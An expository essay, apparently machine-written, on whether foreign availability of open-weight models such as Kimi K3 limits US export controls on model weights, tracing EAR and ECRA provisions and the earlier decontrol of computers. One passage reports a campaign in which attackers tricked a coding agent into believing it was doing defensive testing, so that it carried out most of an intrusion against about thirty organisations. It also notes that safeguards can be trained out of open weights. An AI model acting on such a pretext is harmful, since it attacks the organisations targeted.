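# Foreign availability of open-weight models as a limit on export controls on model weights

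## Model weights, export licences and the idea of foreign availability

Export controls on model weights require developers to get a government licence before sending an AI model's trained parameters abroad. Foreign availability is the much older idea in export law that a control no longer serves its purpose when the buyers it targets can get a comparable item from outside the controlling country. This idea is now relevant to model weights because companies in several countries, led by Chinese firms, post capable models online for anyone to download, while the United States has tried to restrict the export of models that its own companies keep private.

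### Weights, open and closed

An AI model consists of a design, written in computer code, and weights, a very large set of numbers that the code uses to turn an input into an output. A developer starts with weights that produce nonsense, feeds the model large amounts of data, and lets an algorithm adjust the weights until the outputs improve. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs controls on dual-use exports, explained why regulators care about weights in particular in a rule titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS wrote that designs are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, whereas producing new weights for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

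Once training ends, a model's weights are a file. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?* At one byte per parameter, the file would be about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, which makes it an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file and at most sells access to the model.

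A developer that sells access to a model usually hosts it, keeping the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API) and receive only the answers. According to a 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, the telecommunications arm of the Commerce Department, someone who holds the weights can retrain the model cheaply on new data and use the same method to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The holder can also run the model on private or rented machines, where the developer can't see how people use it or cut anyone off. Users of hosted models also find wordings that get around the safeguards, but the developer can respond to that.

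The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible. A download site can remove a file, but people who already have it can still share it. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point where distribution can be stopped. Large models are a partial exception. As NTIA pointed out, they tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are easier to enforce than on a laptop. Kimi K3 is large enough to fall in this group.

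### Why cyber capability is a reason for control

BIS's reasons for controlling model weights in 2025 included chemical and biological weapons, mass surveillance and offensive cyber capability. On cyber capability, it cited an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence's office that AI models could "support powerful offensive cyber operations", and warned that direct access to weights could let malicious actors build agents that carry out advanced attacks. Of BIS's reasons, this one has gained the most supporting evidence since then.

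In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators tricked Anthropic's coding agent into believing that it was doing defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network at only about £65.

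The case is an imperfect argument for controlling weights, because the attackers used a hosted model. A licence requirement on weights would not have affected them, and BIS's 2025 rule put no new restriction on access through an API. The episode does support the narrower point that Anthropic caught the campaign because it ran the model as its own service, while a group with a copy of the weights would have had no provider watching. The attackers also relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and the model invented results that people had to check, so the campaign is weak evidence that models defeat well-kept defences.

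### How a dual-use control works

Dual-use items are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military applications. BIS regulates their export through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), at first under the Export Administration Act of 1979 and now mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The system centres on the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, such as electronics and computers, each divided into five groups that run from equipment to software and technology (Congressional Research Service, 2010, *The Export Administration Act*). Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 2025, BIS created ECCN 4E091 for advanced closed weights, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

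An exporter first asks whether the EAR cover the item, then whether the item is on the control list, and then whether the listed reason for control applies to the destination. If it does, the exporter needs a licence unless a standing exception applies. Even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows, or BIS informs it, that the buyer will use the item for certain weapons work. BIS usually passes applications to other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy, and can announce in advance that it will presume approval or denial for a class of cases. BIS rarely denies applications in ordinary trade. In fiscal year 2008 it approved 84 per cent of about 21,000 applications, denied 1 per cent and returned most of the rest. For weights going to most countries, however, the 2025 rule set a presumption of denial.

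Two extensions make the system reach further than the word "export" suggests.

A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release, so an American laboratory may need a licence to show controlled technology to its own foreign engineer. The licence order that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June 2026 also covered foreign nationals based in the United States.

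The *foreign direct product rule* extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. BIS has written about a dozen versions, each specifying the products and the destinations or users it covers. The version for weights covers models above the control threshold that a developer trains abroad on listed advanced chips, wherever it then sends them. BIS could claim this reach because it found that many foreign developers of advanced models use chips made directly with American technology. The text was still in the regulations in August 2026, although BIS does not enforce the 2025 rule, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

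### Why published weights fall outside

These controls do not apply to published weights. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by being posted on an open website. Published items are not subject to the EAR, so they need no licence under it and the foreign direct product rule does not cover them. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips covered by the rule and then publishes the weights, the rule no longer applies to them.

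An American developer that sends a controlled file to one customer in Brazil needs a licence, while a developer that publishes the same file openly does not. BIS accepted this difference in 2025 because it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and that open release had large benefits, including for small research groups and defensive work. It added that this judgement held "for now".

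BIS can revise the exclusion. In the eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published* keeps some published encryption software under control, along with files that let a machine produce a firearm, but it has no similar exception for weights. Some developers post weights under licences that limit redistribution. It is unclear whether these weights count as published "without restrictions", because the section has no provision for them.

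### The reasoning behind foreign availability

Publication settles the matter for the published file itself. Foreign availability concerns a different file, one that its owner still keeps private and a government could still control. The argument for lifting the control has four steps:

1. The control exists to deny certain buyers a capability.
2. If those buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere, the control does not deny it.
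3. The exporter still pays, in lost sales and in the work of compliance.
4. A control with a cost and no benefit should go.

American officials accepted a version of the second step soon after the Second World War. According to a volume from National Academies Press, they recognised that controls would not work if only the United States applied them and the goods were freely available elsewhere. In response, the United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949, a committee that coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc. The fourth step is therefore not the only option, since a government can try to close off the foreign supply instead. The third step also appears in statute. In ECRA's *Statement of policy*, which Counsel Stack reproduces, Congress allowed export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy".

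The argument is valid as far as it goes, but it leans on four assumptions.

The foreign item has to be of comparable quality, and whether an AI model is comparable depends on the task. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for autonomous intrusion. British and American government testers found a gap of this kind in July 2026. Across 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe result, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of about twenty. Kimi K3 got through a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. It is therefore a partial substitute for a buyer who wants to break into a weakly defended network, but not much of one for a buyer who wants to turn new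 browser flaws into working attacks.

Buyers must also be able to obtain and use the foreign product. A foreign seller may refuse to supply them, or its government may block the sale. Free downloads remove that obstacle, but a model file of several terabytes is of little use without the chips to run it.

The foreign supply must also be large enough. A foreign factory that makes fifty machine tools a year, for example, cannot replace an American industry. Weights differ from almost everything else on the control list because a single posted file can serve every buyer in the world, and any shortage is of the hardware needed to run them.

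The last assumption is that the exporter's own version adds no harm. This does not follow from the other assumptions, though supporters of decontrol tend to treat it as if it does. Another supplier can bring lower prices, better support or a version that is easier to misuse. NTIA favoured judging open models by the risk they add to what already exists, but it also warned that the presence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

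Another difficulty is that the second step treats denial as all or nothing, when much of what a control achieves is delay. BIS said in 2025 that it wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models and to develop protections before the weights spread. Commey models this delay by supposing that, while the control holds, a group of users finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that the group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the controlled model is worth *q* to the group, the control withholds an expected value of q·e^(−λt) at that date. λ is the total rate across all routes to a substitute: foreign releases, theft, independent development, access through intermediaries, and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

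Foreign availability in its classic form is the extreme case, in which a substitute is available immediately and the control withholds nothing. Commey's baseline rates, which are assumed rather than measured, are λ = 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and λ = 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At these rates, the control still withholds about 39 per cent of the model's value from the adversaries and about 50 per cent from the defenders after one year, and roughly 15 and 25 per cent after two. A control can therefore hold back the people patching systems for longer than the people attacking them. Commey does not conclude that release is better. Opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill, may have a rate close to zero, in which case the control withholds nearly everything from them. A finding of availability under the statute therefore needs to specify who can obtain the substitute.

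### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about open models and export control often treat three different facts as one. Suppose BIS wants to control an American company's closed model.

When a company has publicly posted its own model weights, the publication exclusion applies and BIS has no jurisdiction over them, however dangerous the model may be and whether or not anyone else offers something similar.

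*An equivalent is public.* The company keeps its weights private, but another developer has published a model at least as capable. The publication exclusion doesn't cover the company's weights, because they are unpublished. The company needs a separate exemption, and the 2025 BIS rule included one for closed models less capable than the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would divert a weaker closed model when a stronger one was freely available. The published model can come from anywhere, including another American company, so this condition can hold without a foreign supplier. Establishing that it holds requires measuring the two models against each other.

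Foreign availability in the strict sense means that an equivalent is available from a foreign source. The foreign model may be closed, with its owner selling copies or access by contract, so a finding of foreign availability has to cover quality, access and supply together. BIS also used this reasoning in the 2025 rule, which left models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations uncontrolled, partly because comparable models were "available from foreign sources" and controls on them "would be ineffective".

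People often merge the second and third conditions because a release like Kimi K3 meets both for any American closed model that it matches. The difference matters if the foreign supply is later cut off. If a foreign company stops selling access to a closed model, or its government forbids the sale, foreign availability ends and the case for an American control returns. If the company has already posted the weights, a ban affects only its future models, and buyers keep the version they have downloaded.

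## The foreign availability rule in American export law

Under the Export Administration Act of 1979 (EAA), a successful claim of foreign availability could oblige the government to stop requiring a licence. Congress repealed that rule in 2018. The regulations that implemented it still exist, but a developer of model weights would find them hard to use.

### What Congress required

The U.S. Congress passed an early version of the rule in 1977. If a product was freely available abroad, the President could control its export only on evidence that leaving it uncontrolled would harm national security. He then had to open talks with the governments of the supplying countries.

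The U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix* contains the 1979 Act with its later amendments. The general bar in section 4(c) covered both foreign policy and national security controls. In 1985 Congress changed the quantity test from "significant" to "sufficient" and added that the foreign supply must make the control ineffective in achieving its purposes. The quantity needed to meet the test then depended on the control's purpose. A few machines might be enough if the target country needed only a few.

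Section 5(f) set out the procedure for applying the rule to national security controls. Commerce had to review foreign supply continuously and run an Office of Foreign Availability to collect the evidence. Once the Secretary of Commerce determined that the target countries could get a comparable item elsewhere, the Secretary could not require a licence while it remained available. The Secretary could make this determination without the agreement of the Defense Department or any other agency. The President could keep the licence requirement by determining that removing it would harm national security, but the Secretary then had to publish the reasons and an estimate of the economic cost.

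Section 5(h) also let technical advisory committees, made up of industry and government members, certify to the Secretary that an item had become available abroad. The committee sent the same certificate to Congress. Commerce had to appoint a committee for products that were hard to evaluate if a substantial part of the industry asked for one.

In 1988 Congress also made national security controls that the United States maintained alone expire after six months, with two exceptions. If the Secretary had found that there was no foreign availability, the government could keep renewing the control for six months at a time. If the President was actively negotiating for other countries to adopt the control, the government could renew it twice. The President had to report to Congress before each renewal. The government therefore had to keep justifying a unilateral control even if no exporter had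 complained about it.

### Making a claim

Part 768 of the EAR, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, sets out the detailed procedure. Anyone may ask BIS to decontrol an item at any time. An exporter may also claim foreign availability to obtain a single licence that BIS has refused on national security grounds, but must file within 90 days of the refusal. Advisory committees may certify availability only to "controlled countries", 25 states including China, Russia and North Korea. The Secretary may also open an assessment without a request.

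A successful foreign availability claim for a single licence gives the exporter less than decontrol would, because the Secretary approves only the items, quantities and countries on the application. The Secretary will still refuse the licence if the shipment would by itself make the control ineffective.

Every claim has to pass four tests.

| Test | What it requires | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
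| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can obtain it from a third country | Advertisements, sales receipts, shipping documents, an eyewitness report of the item in use |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | The manufacturer's name and address, a report that it has no financial link to a US company |
| Sufficient quantity | The supply is large enough to make the US control ineffective; for a controlled country, it meets that country's military needs | Serial production, foreign stocks, spare factory capacity |
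| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics in the US control entry and is alike in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the control's purpose | A sample, operating manuals, a comparison by an independent laboratory |

BIS ordinarily does not count an item as available to friendly countries if they can get it only under licence from a government that cooperates with American controls. For controlled countries, under the EAA, an item still counted as available if the Secretary judged the supplier country's export restrictions ineffective. The item's presence on that country's control list was not enough to show that the restrictions worked.

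Congress set rules of evidence that favoured exporters. The Secretary had to accept an applicant's written statements if reasonable evidence supported them and no reliable evidence contradicted them. That evidence could include catalogues, trade articles and photographs. Part 768 allows the same kinds of material but does not repeat the duty to accept the applicant's statements. BIS weighs everything it has gathered, including intelligence and an analysis of the target country's military needs.

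A claim then goes through these steps:

1. BIS checks whether the submission contains enough evidence that foreign availability may exist. If not, it looks for more.
2. BIS opens an assessment, announces it in the *Federal Register* and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for information.
3. BIS recommends a finding to the Secretary, who decides within four months of the opening.
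4. Within five months of the opening, the Secretary informs the claimant and publishes the result.

The deadlines in Part 768 are weaker than the ones Congress wrote. The four months in section 5(f) ran from the day Commerce received the claim, but in Part 768 they run from the day BIS opens the assessment, and BIS decides when it has enough evidence to open one. Under the EAA, Commerce also lost the power to require a licence for the item if it missed the deadline for publishing its answer. Part 768 has no such penalty. The deadline for answering a committee's certificate is shorter, at 90 days, and an assessment that the Secretary starts has no deadline.

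If the Secretary finds that foreign availability does not exist, the claimant can appeal within the Commerce Department. If the Secretary finds that it does exist, BIS usually removes the licence requirement or grants the disputed licence. For items that the United States controlled jointly with its allies, the government first consults those allies for up to four months. The President may keep the control despite a finding of foreign availability, and no one can appeal that decision.

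When the Secretary decontrols an item because of foreign availability, BIS must also decontrol similar items whose technical parameters are no higher. It would make little sense to restrict a slow machine after releasing a fast one. BIS used similar reasoning in 2025 when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. Decontrol is reversible, because BIS can reopen a case if the foreign supply disappears.

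The EAA provided a simpler procedure for exports to friendly countries. The foreign item only had to be of "similar" quality and available without effective restrictions. A licence application for an eligible item took effect automatically after 20 working days unless Commerce objected to the user or took a short extension. Part 768 still describes this procedure, but the supplement meant to list the eligible items is empty.

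### Keeping a control while negotiating

Congress saw ending the foreign supply as an alternative to decontrol. One of the EAA's opening findings was that foreign availability "should be eliminated through negotiations and other appropriate means whenever possible". The President could therefore keep a control, but had a duty to try to end that supply.

Part 768 calls the President's decision a National Security Override. It lasts six months, during which the government must actively negotiate with the countries that supply the item. The President can extend it by up to twelve months, for a maximum of 18 in total, after certifying to Congress that the talks are progressing and determining that decontrol would still harm national security. If the foreign supply continues after the override ends, BIS must remove the licence requirement. The EAA also directed the President to open talks whenever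 he had reason to believe that a foreign supply was about to appear and that negotiation could prevent it.

If a supplier country agreed to cooperate, the United States could no longer require a licence to export the item there. This bargain suits an allied country that makes the same machine as an American company and might sell it to an adversary, but not an adversary that makes the product itself. If China had agreed to stop supplying an item, the EAA would have required the United States to allow licence-free exports of the American version to China.

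Presidents also had a way around the procedure. In 1996 President Clinton disapplied the foreign availability rules for encryption products by executive order.

### What the 2018 reform kept

The Export Administration Act (EAA) was a temporary statute that Congress renewed for short periods. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the last extension ran out in August 2001. Presidents then kept the licensing system going by declaring a national emergency and using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

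In 2018 ECRA gave the system a permanent basis again and repealed all of the EAA except three sections on sanctions. The repealed sections included 4(c), 5(f) and 5(h). A transition clause in ECRA kept existing regulations in force until Commerce changed them, so Part 768 stayed in force after the law it implemented was repealed. On 26 June 2026 it still cited sections 5(f) and 5(h) as its authority. It also still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO members, as controlled countries, but not Iran.

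ECRA has no procedure of its own for assessing foreign availability. It doesn't let exporters file claims, it doesn't define comparable quality, and it sets no deadline for an answer. No finding under it requires Commerce to lift a control. It deals with foreign supply in two other ways.

Paragraph 6 of the statement of policy at 50 U.S.C. 4811 states that when foreign suppliers widely offer an item, controls that the United States applies alone "generally are less effective" at keeping it from buyers. It adds that unilateral controls "should be limited" to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. Congress kept the economic observation behind the old rule but dropped the prohibition. A "less effective" control may still be worth having, and an official could name some interest that almost any control on advanced AI protects.

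Paragraph 11 gives an exporter a better argument, because it allows the government to use its powers under ECRA "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. The exporter could argue that a unilateral control on something anyone can download furthers none of them. But those objectives include preserving American military superiority, and paragraph 6 accepts some unilateral controls. The exporter would have difficulty showing that such a general list forbids a particular licence requirement.

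ECRA also kept a weaker form of the duty to negotiate. Under section 4812, the President must seek the cooperation of other governments in imposing consistent controls. The section sets no deadline, and the American control does not lapse if the attempt fails.

ECRA's other provision on foreign supply is section 4817, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies". These are technologies essential to national security that certain existing control lists do not already cover. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the officials who identify them must take three things into account:

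- the development of these technologies in foreign countries
- the effect that controls may have on their development in the United States
- how effective controls would be in limiting their spread to foreign countries

These factors require officials to consider much the same question as the old rule did, but Congress did not require any particular outcome based on their answer. Officials could conclude that a control would barely slow the spread of a technology and still recommend it. The identification process must include a period for public comment, but the Secretary can also impose interim controls by telling a single company that it needs a licence. Commerce used this power against Anthropic in June 2026.

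The law also restricts unilateral controls less than it once did. Under section 4817, the State Department must propose each identified technology to the relevant multilateral control groups. If a group has not added it after three years, the agency in charge "may determine" whether to continue the American control. In 1988, Congress made a similar unilateral control expire after six months unless the government could justify renewing it.

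### Testing the rule on model weights

BIS cited its general powers to control exports and maintain the control list (sections 4812 and 4813) as the basis for the 2025 rule, rather than section 4817. It therefore had no legal duty to weigh the three factors, although it did consider foreign supply when it set the threshold for control.

A developer wanting to challenge ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, would have to use Part 768. The procedure covers any "commodity, software, or technology", so weights are not excluded for being digital. The obstacle is the scope clause, which applies Part 768 only to the extent that items are "controlled for national security purposes". ECCN 4E091 lists its reasons for control as "RS, AT", meaning regional stability and anti-terrorism, and does not include national security (NS). The regional stability control applies worldwide, while the anti-terrorism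 control adds a licence requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

The developer could answer that the scope clause refers to purposes and that BIS justified the control on weights mainly on national security grounds. That is a fair reading of the phrase alone, but the rest of the regulations count against it. In the same 2025 rule, BIS listed both NS and RS as reasons for controlling certain encryption equipment, so it treated them as different reasons. Part 768 also provides that a positive finding removes controls imposed "for national security reasons" and leaves the effect on foreign policy controls to a separate decision. Section 5(f) likewise covered only licences required under the EAA's national security section.

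The developer's claim would therefore probably fail before BIS compared any models. This also gives BIS a good deal of control over the procedure, because it chooses the reason for control when it writes an entry. Under the EAA, avoiding the national security label would not have avoided the issue altogether, because the general bar in section 4(c) also covered foreign policy controls and section 6(h) separately addressed the foreign availability of items under those controls. ECRA repealed both sections.

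If BIS had added NS to the entry, a claim based on a published Chinese model would have passed three of the four tests fairly easily. The developer is outside the United States, the model is made in China and other countries can download it, and quantity is no obstacle for a downloadable file. BIS already lists a comparison by an independent laboratory as acceptable evidence.

Comparable quality is harder to show because a foreign item must have the characteristics in the control entry as well as resemble the American product. The characteristic in ECCN 4E091 is training with at least 10^26 operations. A Chinese model trained with fewer operations would not have that characteristic, even if it performed as well as an American one. BIS wrote in January 2025 that it knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold, so on a literal reading no claim based on a published model could have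 succeeded then. A later claimant would have to establish how much computation a foreign company had used, which the company might not publish. BIS could fix this by measuring capability directly, as it did when it exempted models less capable than the best published one.

If a claim did succeed, the negotiation clause would do little for the government. A President could keep the control for up to 18 months while asking China to end the availability, but the talks could affect only later models. After that, BIS would have to decontrol the American model.

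### Limits on judicial review

An exporter who thinks an agency has ignored the law can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside unlawful or unreasonable decisions, but export control has mostly been an exception. According to National Academies Press, the EAA was the only major export control statute that exempted Commerce's actions from judicial review under the APA. So even when foreign availability was a rule, an exporter had little chance of getting a court to enforce it.

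The exemption weakened when the EAA lapsed. The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that IEEPA did not address judicial review and relied on the APA instead. ECRA later removed that basis for review. Under section 4821, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, neither the APA's provisions on judicial review nor its requirements for public notice and comment apply to functions exercised under ECRA's export control powers. BIS relied on the exemption from notice and comment when it issued the 2025 rule without first consulting the public.

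Courts can still stop an agency that acts *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but this offers companies little protection, as the case of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, shows. In 2020 Commerce added the company to the Entity List, which bars listed foreign parties from receiving most American exports, because of alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company unsuccessfully sought a preliminary injunction, arguing that ECRA's provision for the list mentioned threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism but not human rights.

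Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that a challenger must show a plain violation of a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory", not just an ordinary mistake in reading the statute. He quoted an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The court also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security. It relied, too, on a clause in ECRA that lets Commerce take any other necessary action the law does not prohibit.

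ECRA's language on foreign availability is unlikely to meet this standard. Advice that unilateral controls "should be limited" is not a clear prohibition, and a duty to consider certain factors does not determine the outcome. The old words "may not" in section 5(f) were much closer to what the court requires, though the President's override would still have been an obstacle. A developer might have a slightly stronger case if officials had skipped the section 4817 factors entirely, but it would have to prove this about decisions made largely in private.

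Part 768 is a regulation, and Katsas questioned whether an agency's breach of its own regulations can ever support an *ultra vires* claim, since these claims concern limits set by Congress. The court left the question open because it found that the company would lose either way. If BIS refused to open an assessment for a product that fell within Part 768, the exporter might therefore be unable to challenge the refusal in court. Constitutional claims are a separate matter. Changji Esquel had also sued under the Due Process Clause, but it did not base its request for an injunction on that claim.

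### A policy argument with occasional legal weight

Foreign availability is not a binding limit on controls over model weights. Commerce must consider it when acting under section 4817. Under ECRA's general powers, which BIS used in 2025, foreign availability is a policy argument that Congress has endorsed in broad terms. Part 768 still contains something close to a binding rule, but it applies only to items that BIS controls for national security reasons, and courts may be unwilling to enforce it.

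Foreign availability can still influence what BIS does. In the 2025 rule, BIS limited the control to frontier models because it expected that "increasingly powerful models will continue to be available from foreign sources". No statute required that limit, so a later administration could change it without first showing that foreign models had fallen behind.

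## Earlier tests of the rule: personal computers and encryption

The foreign availability rule in the Export Administration Act of 1979 was legally binding, but its effect depended on whether officials were willing to apply it. In 1989 the Commerce Department used it to lift controls on exports of personal computers to the Soviet bloc, over the Pentagon's objections. In 1996 President Clinton set it aside for encryption products because he judged that exporting them could do harm even if foreign suppliers offered comparable products.

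### The 1989 decision on personal computers

American computer makers had been asking for looser export controls for some time. *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls* (Lachica, 1987) reported that the Commerce Department was surveying the world supply of 16-bit personal computers at their request. The companies could already sell these machines to the Soviet bloc in small numbers, but Commerce and the Pentagon examined each licence application. Any shipment of more than ten units also needed approval from CoCom, the allied committee in Paris. Suppliers in Taiwan and Singapore sold equivalent machines freely.

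GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a review by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce took an average of 16 months to complete a foreign availability case, although the Act had envisioned 90 days. Some unfinished cases had been open for up to 47 months. Commerce was also reluctant to publish a finding unless the Defense Department agreed with it, even though the law did not require this.

In July 1989 the Commerce Department went ahead with decontrolling AT-class computers without the Pentagon's approval. These were IBM's PC AT and its many copies, built around Intel's 80286 chip. *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that the Pentagon had argued against decontrol throughout an 18-month review between departments. A formal change of policy would have needed the Pentagon's approval. Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher instead issued a finding,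 which he had the power to do alone, that the computers were already widely available to the Soviet bloc.

The evidence of foreign availability was strong. Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* reports Mosbacher's statement that such computers were available in 11 countries and from 70 vendors outside CoCom. The Soviet bloc had obtained machines made in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China. Commerce also had evidence that factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, two of the countries the control targeted, were assembling AT-compatible computers.

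Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called in reporters the next day to object that the decision would give the Soviet bloc "significant capabilities they do not now possess". Current and former Pentagon officials told the Los Angeles Times that large networks of these computers could improve Soviet research, logistics and communications. One former official added that American forces used the Apple II, a comparable machine, to plan the targeting of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe.

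Most of the Pentagon's argument showed that the computers had military uses, which was why they were controlled. To rebut the finding, the Pentagon needed to show that the foreign machines were too few or too low in quality. The point about networks comes closest, since a military that wants thousands of linked computers may not get them from a small number of imports. But with 70 vendors outside CoCom, the Soviet bloc's main constraint was probably money. An Apple spokesman quoted in Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades* said that the bloc lacked the hard currency for large sales. President Bush backed Mosbacher.

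The United States had been the only one of CoCom's 17 members to oppose selling these computers to the bloc, and some European governments wanted to go further than Mosbacher had. The final order, which took effect on 15 August, therefore covered more than the July announcement. Lachica (1989) reported in *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* that the order added a more powerful IBM desktop and laptops, which Commerce had at first left out at the Pentagon's insistence. Commerce kept controls on computers with Intel's faster 80386 chip, and on military versions and certain graphics workstations, even those no more powerful than the freed desktops. Exporters had to ship complete systems rather than parts.

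In this case, the rule worked about as Congress intended, but only after a long delay and for a product that was no longer advanced. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), which reviewed the decision, called the procedure "seriously flawed". Terms such as "sufficient quantity" had no satisfactory working definition, so each agency interpreted them to suit its own concerns. Agencies also looked for evidence that the target countries were already using a product, and by then the technology had advanced.

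The subpanel suggested identifying uncontrollable products by their market characteristics instead. Computer hardware that met six of eight conditions would be treated as a commodity and left uncontrolled. The conditions included cumulative world production of at least a million units, a price below $25,000, a volume under one cubic metre and at least two source countries outside CoCom. AT-class computers easily met the test. The subpanel also proposed that controls expire automatically after a set period unless an agency objected. The period might be two years for a product costing $4,000 or less and ten years for one costing $1 million or more.

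### Computer thresholds in the 1990s and early 2000s

Controls on faster computers relied on a performance limit that kept going out of date. In 1988 Congress defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of 160 million floating-point operations per second. In the 1991 critique *Export Controls*, Kuttner pointed out that the Cray-1 had reached that speed in 1976 and that some machines costing less than $1 million by then exceeded 1,000 million. Intel had proposed a limit that would adjust automatically, under which a supercomputer outside CoCom would be any machine more than 25 per cent as fast as the fastest computer in commercial service. The Pentagon and the Energy Department thought this too risky.

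The government raised the limits by separate decisions instead. It came to measure performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to Tech Monitor, the Commerce Department's Office of Foreign Availability decided in the early 1990s to raise the threshold below which computers needed no licence from 12.5 to 67 MTOPS. It had to consult CoCom before applying the change to the former communist states.

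Larger increases followed under President Clinton. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes a 1993 announcement that raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS after heavy industry lobbying. The implementing rule, *Computers* (1994), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), set the threshold at 1,500. By October 1995 officials were saying that former supercomputer technology was "readily available in laptop computers", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers*.

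In 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration sorted countries into tiers, with different limits on computer exports for each. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. A bureau rule of August 1999 began a rapid series of increases in the Tier 3 limits. When the White House announced the next increase a few months later, the industry association CCIA (2000) welcomed it, but only as "a temporary reprieve". In the Federal Register (2000), the government justified a further increase by citing the "widespread commercial availability" of computers up to the new level. The bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) also cited the ease of linking ordinary computers into clusters. Availability was again the main argument for the increase that GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reviewed.

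| Date | Change affecting Tier 3 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | A licensing threshold rises from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS | Bureau of Export Administration |
| Early 2000 | White House announces decontrol below 12,300 MTOPS, with advance notice to Commerce still required above 12,500 | CCIA |
| October 2000 | The level for advance notice rises from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS | Federal Register |
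| January 2001 | The limit rises to 85,000 MTOPS | Bureau of Export Administration |
| January 2002 | President announces a rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS | GAO |

By 2001, ordinary computers had caught up with the old limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2003) put most new desktop computers that year at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, enough to count as supercomputers under the 1994 rule.

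GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) criticised the report the President used to justify that year's new export limits, because it implied more foreign supply than the evidence supported. A study sponsored by Commerce and Defense had found that American companies and their foreign partners "overwhelmingly dominate" the market for most high-performance computers. The government's better argument was that it could no longer keep track of the American products. A Commerce official said in a Department of Commerce (1999) statement that microprocessors were "widely distributed, highly portable" and in almost every computer.

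That argument concerns mass-market availability, which does not depend on a foreign supplier. A bill described at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000 would have written both "foreign availability" and "mass-market" status into the export statute. The Senate passed a similar bill in 2001 by 85 votes to 14, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the House never voted on it.

At least one increase also went further than the evidence supported. The Bush administration defended the 2002 limit partly by predicting that powerful machines with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be widely available. According to IT World Canada, GAO found that this availability "has not materialized" and that the government had relied too heavily on information from the computer industry.

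The earlier relaxations also had a downside. In 1997 it emerged that American high-performance computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese research facilities with possible military links. Johnston notes that Congress tightened the rules that November. It is unclear how much the computers helped. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that simulating a nuclear explosion also takes computer codes and data from real tests, which few countries have. A country that already has them can use a faster computer to reduce its testing and conceal its progress.

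### Encryption and Executive Order 13026

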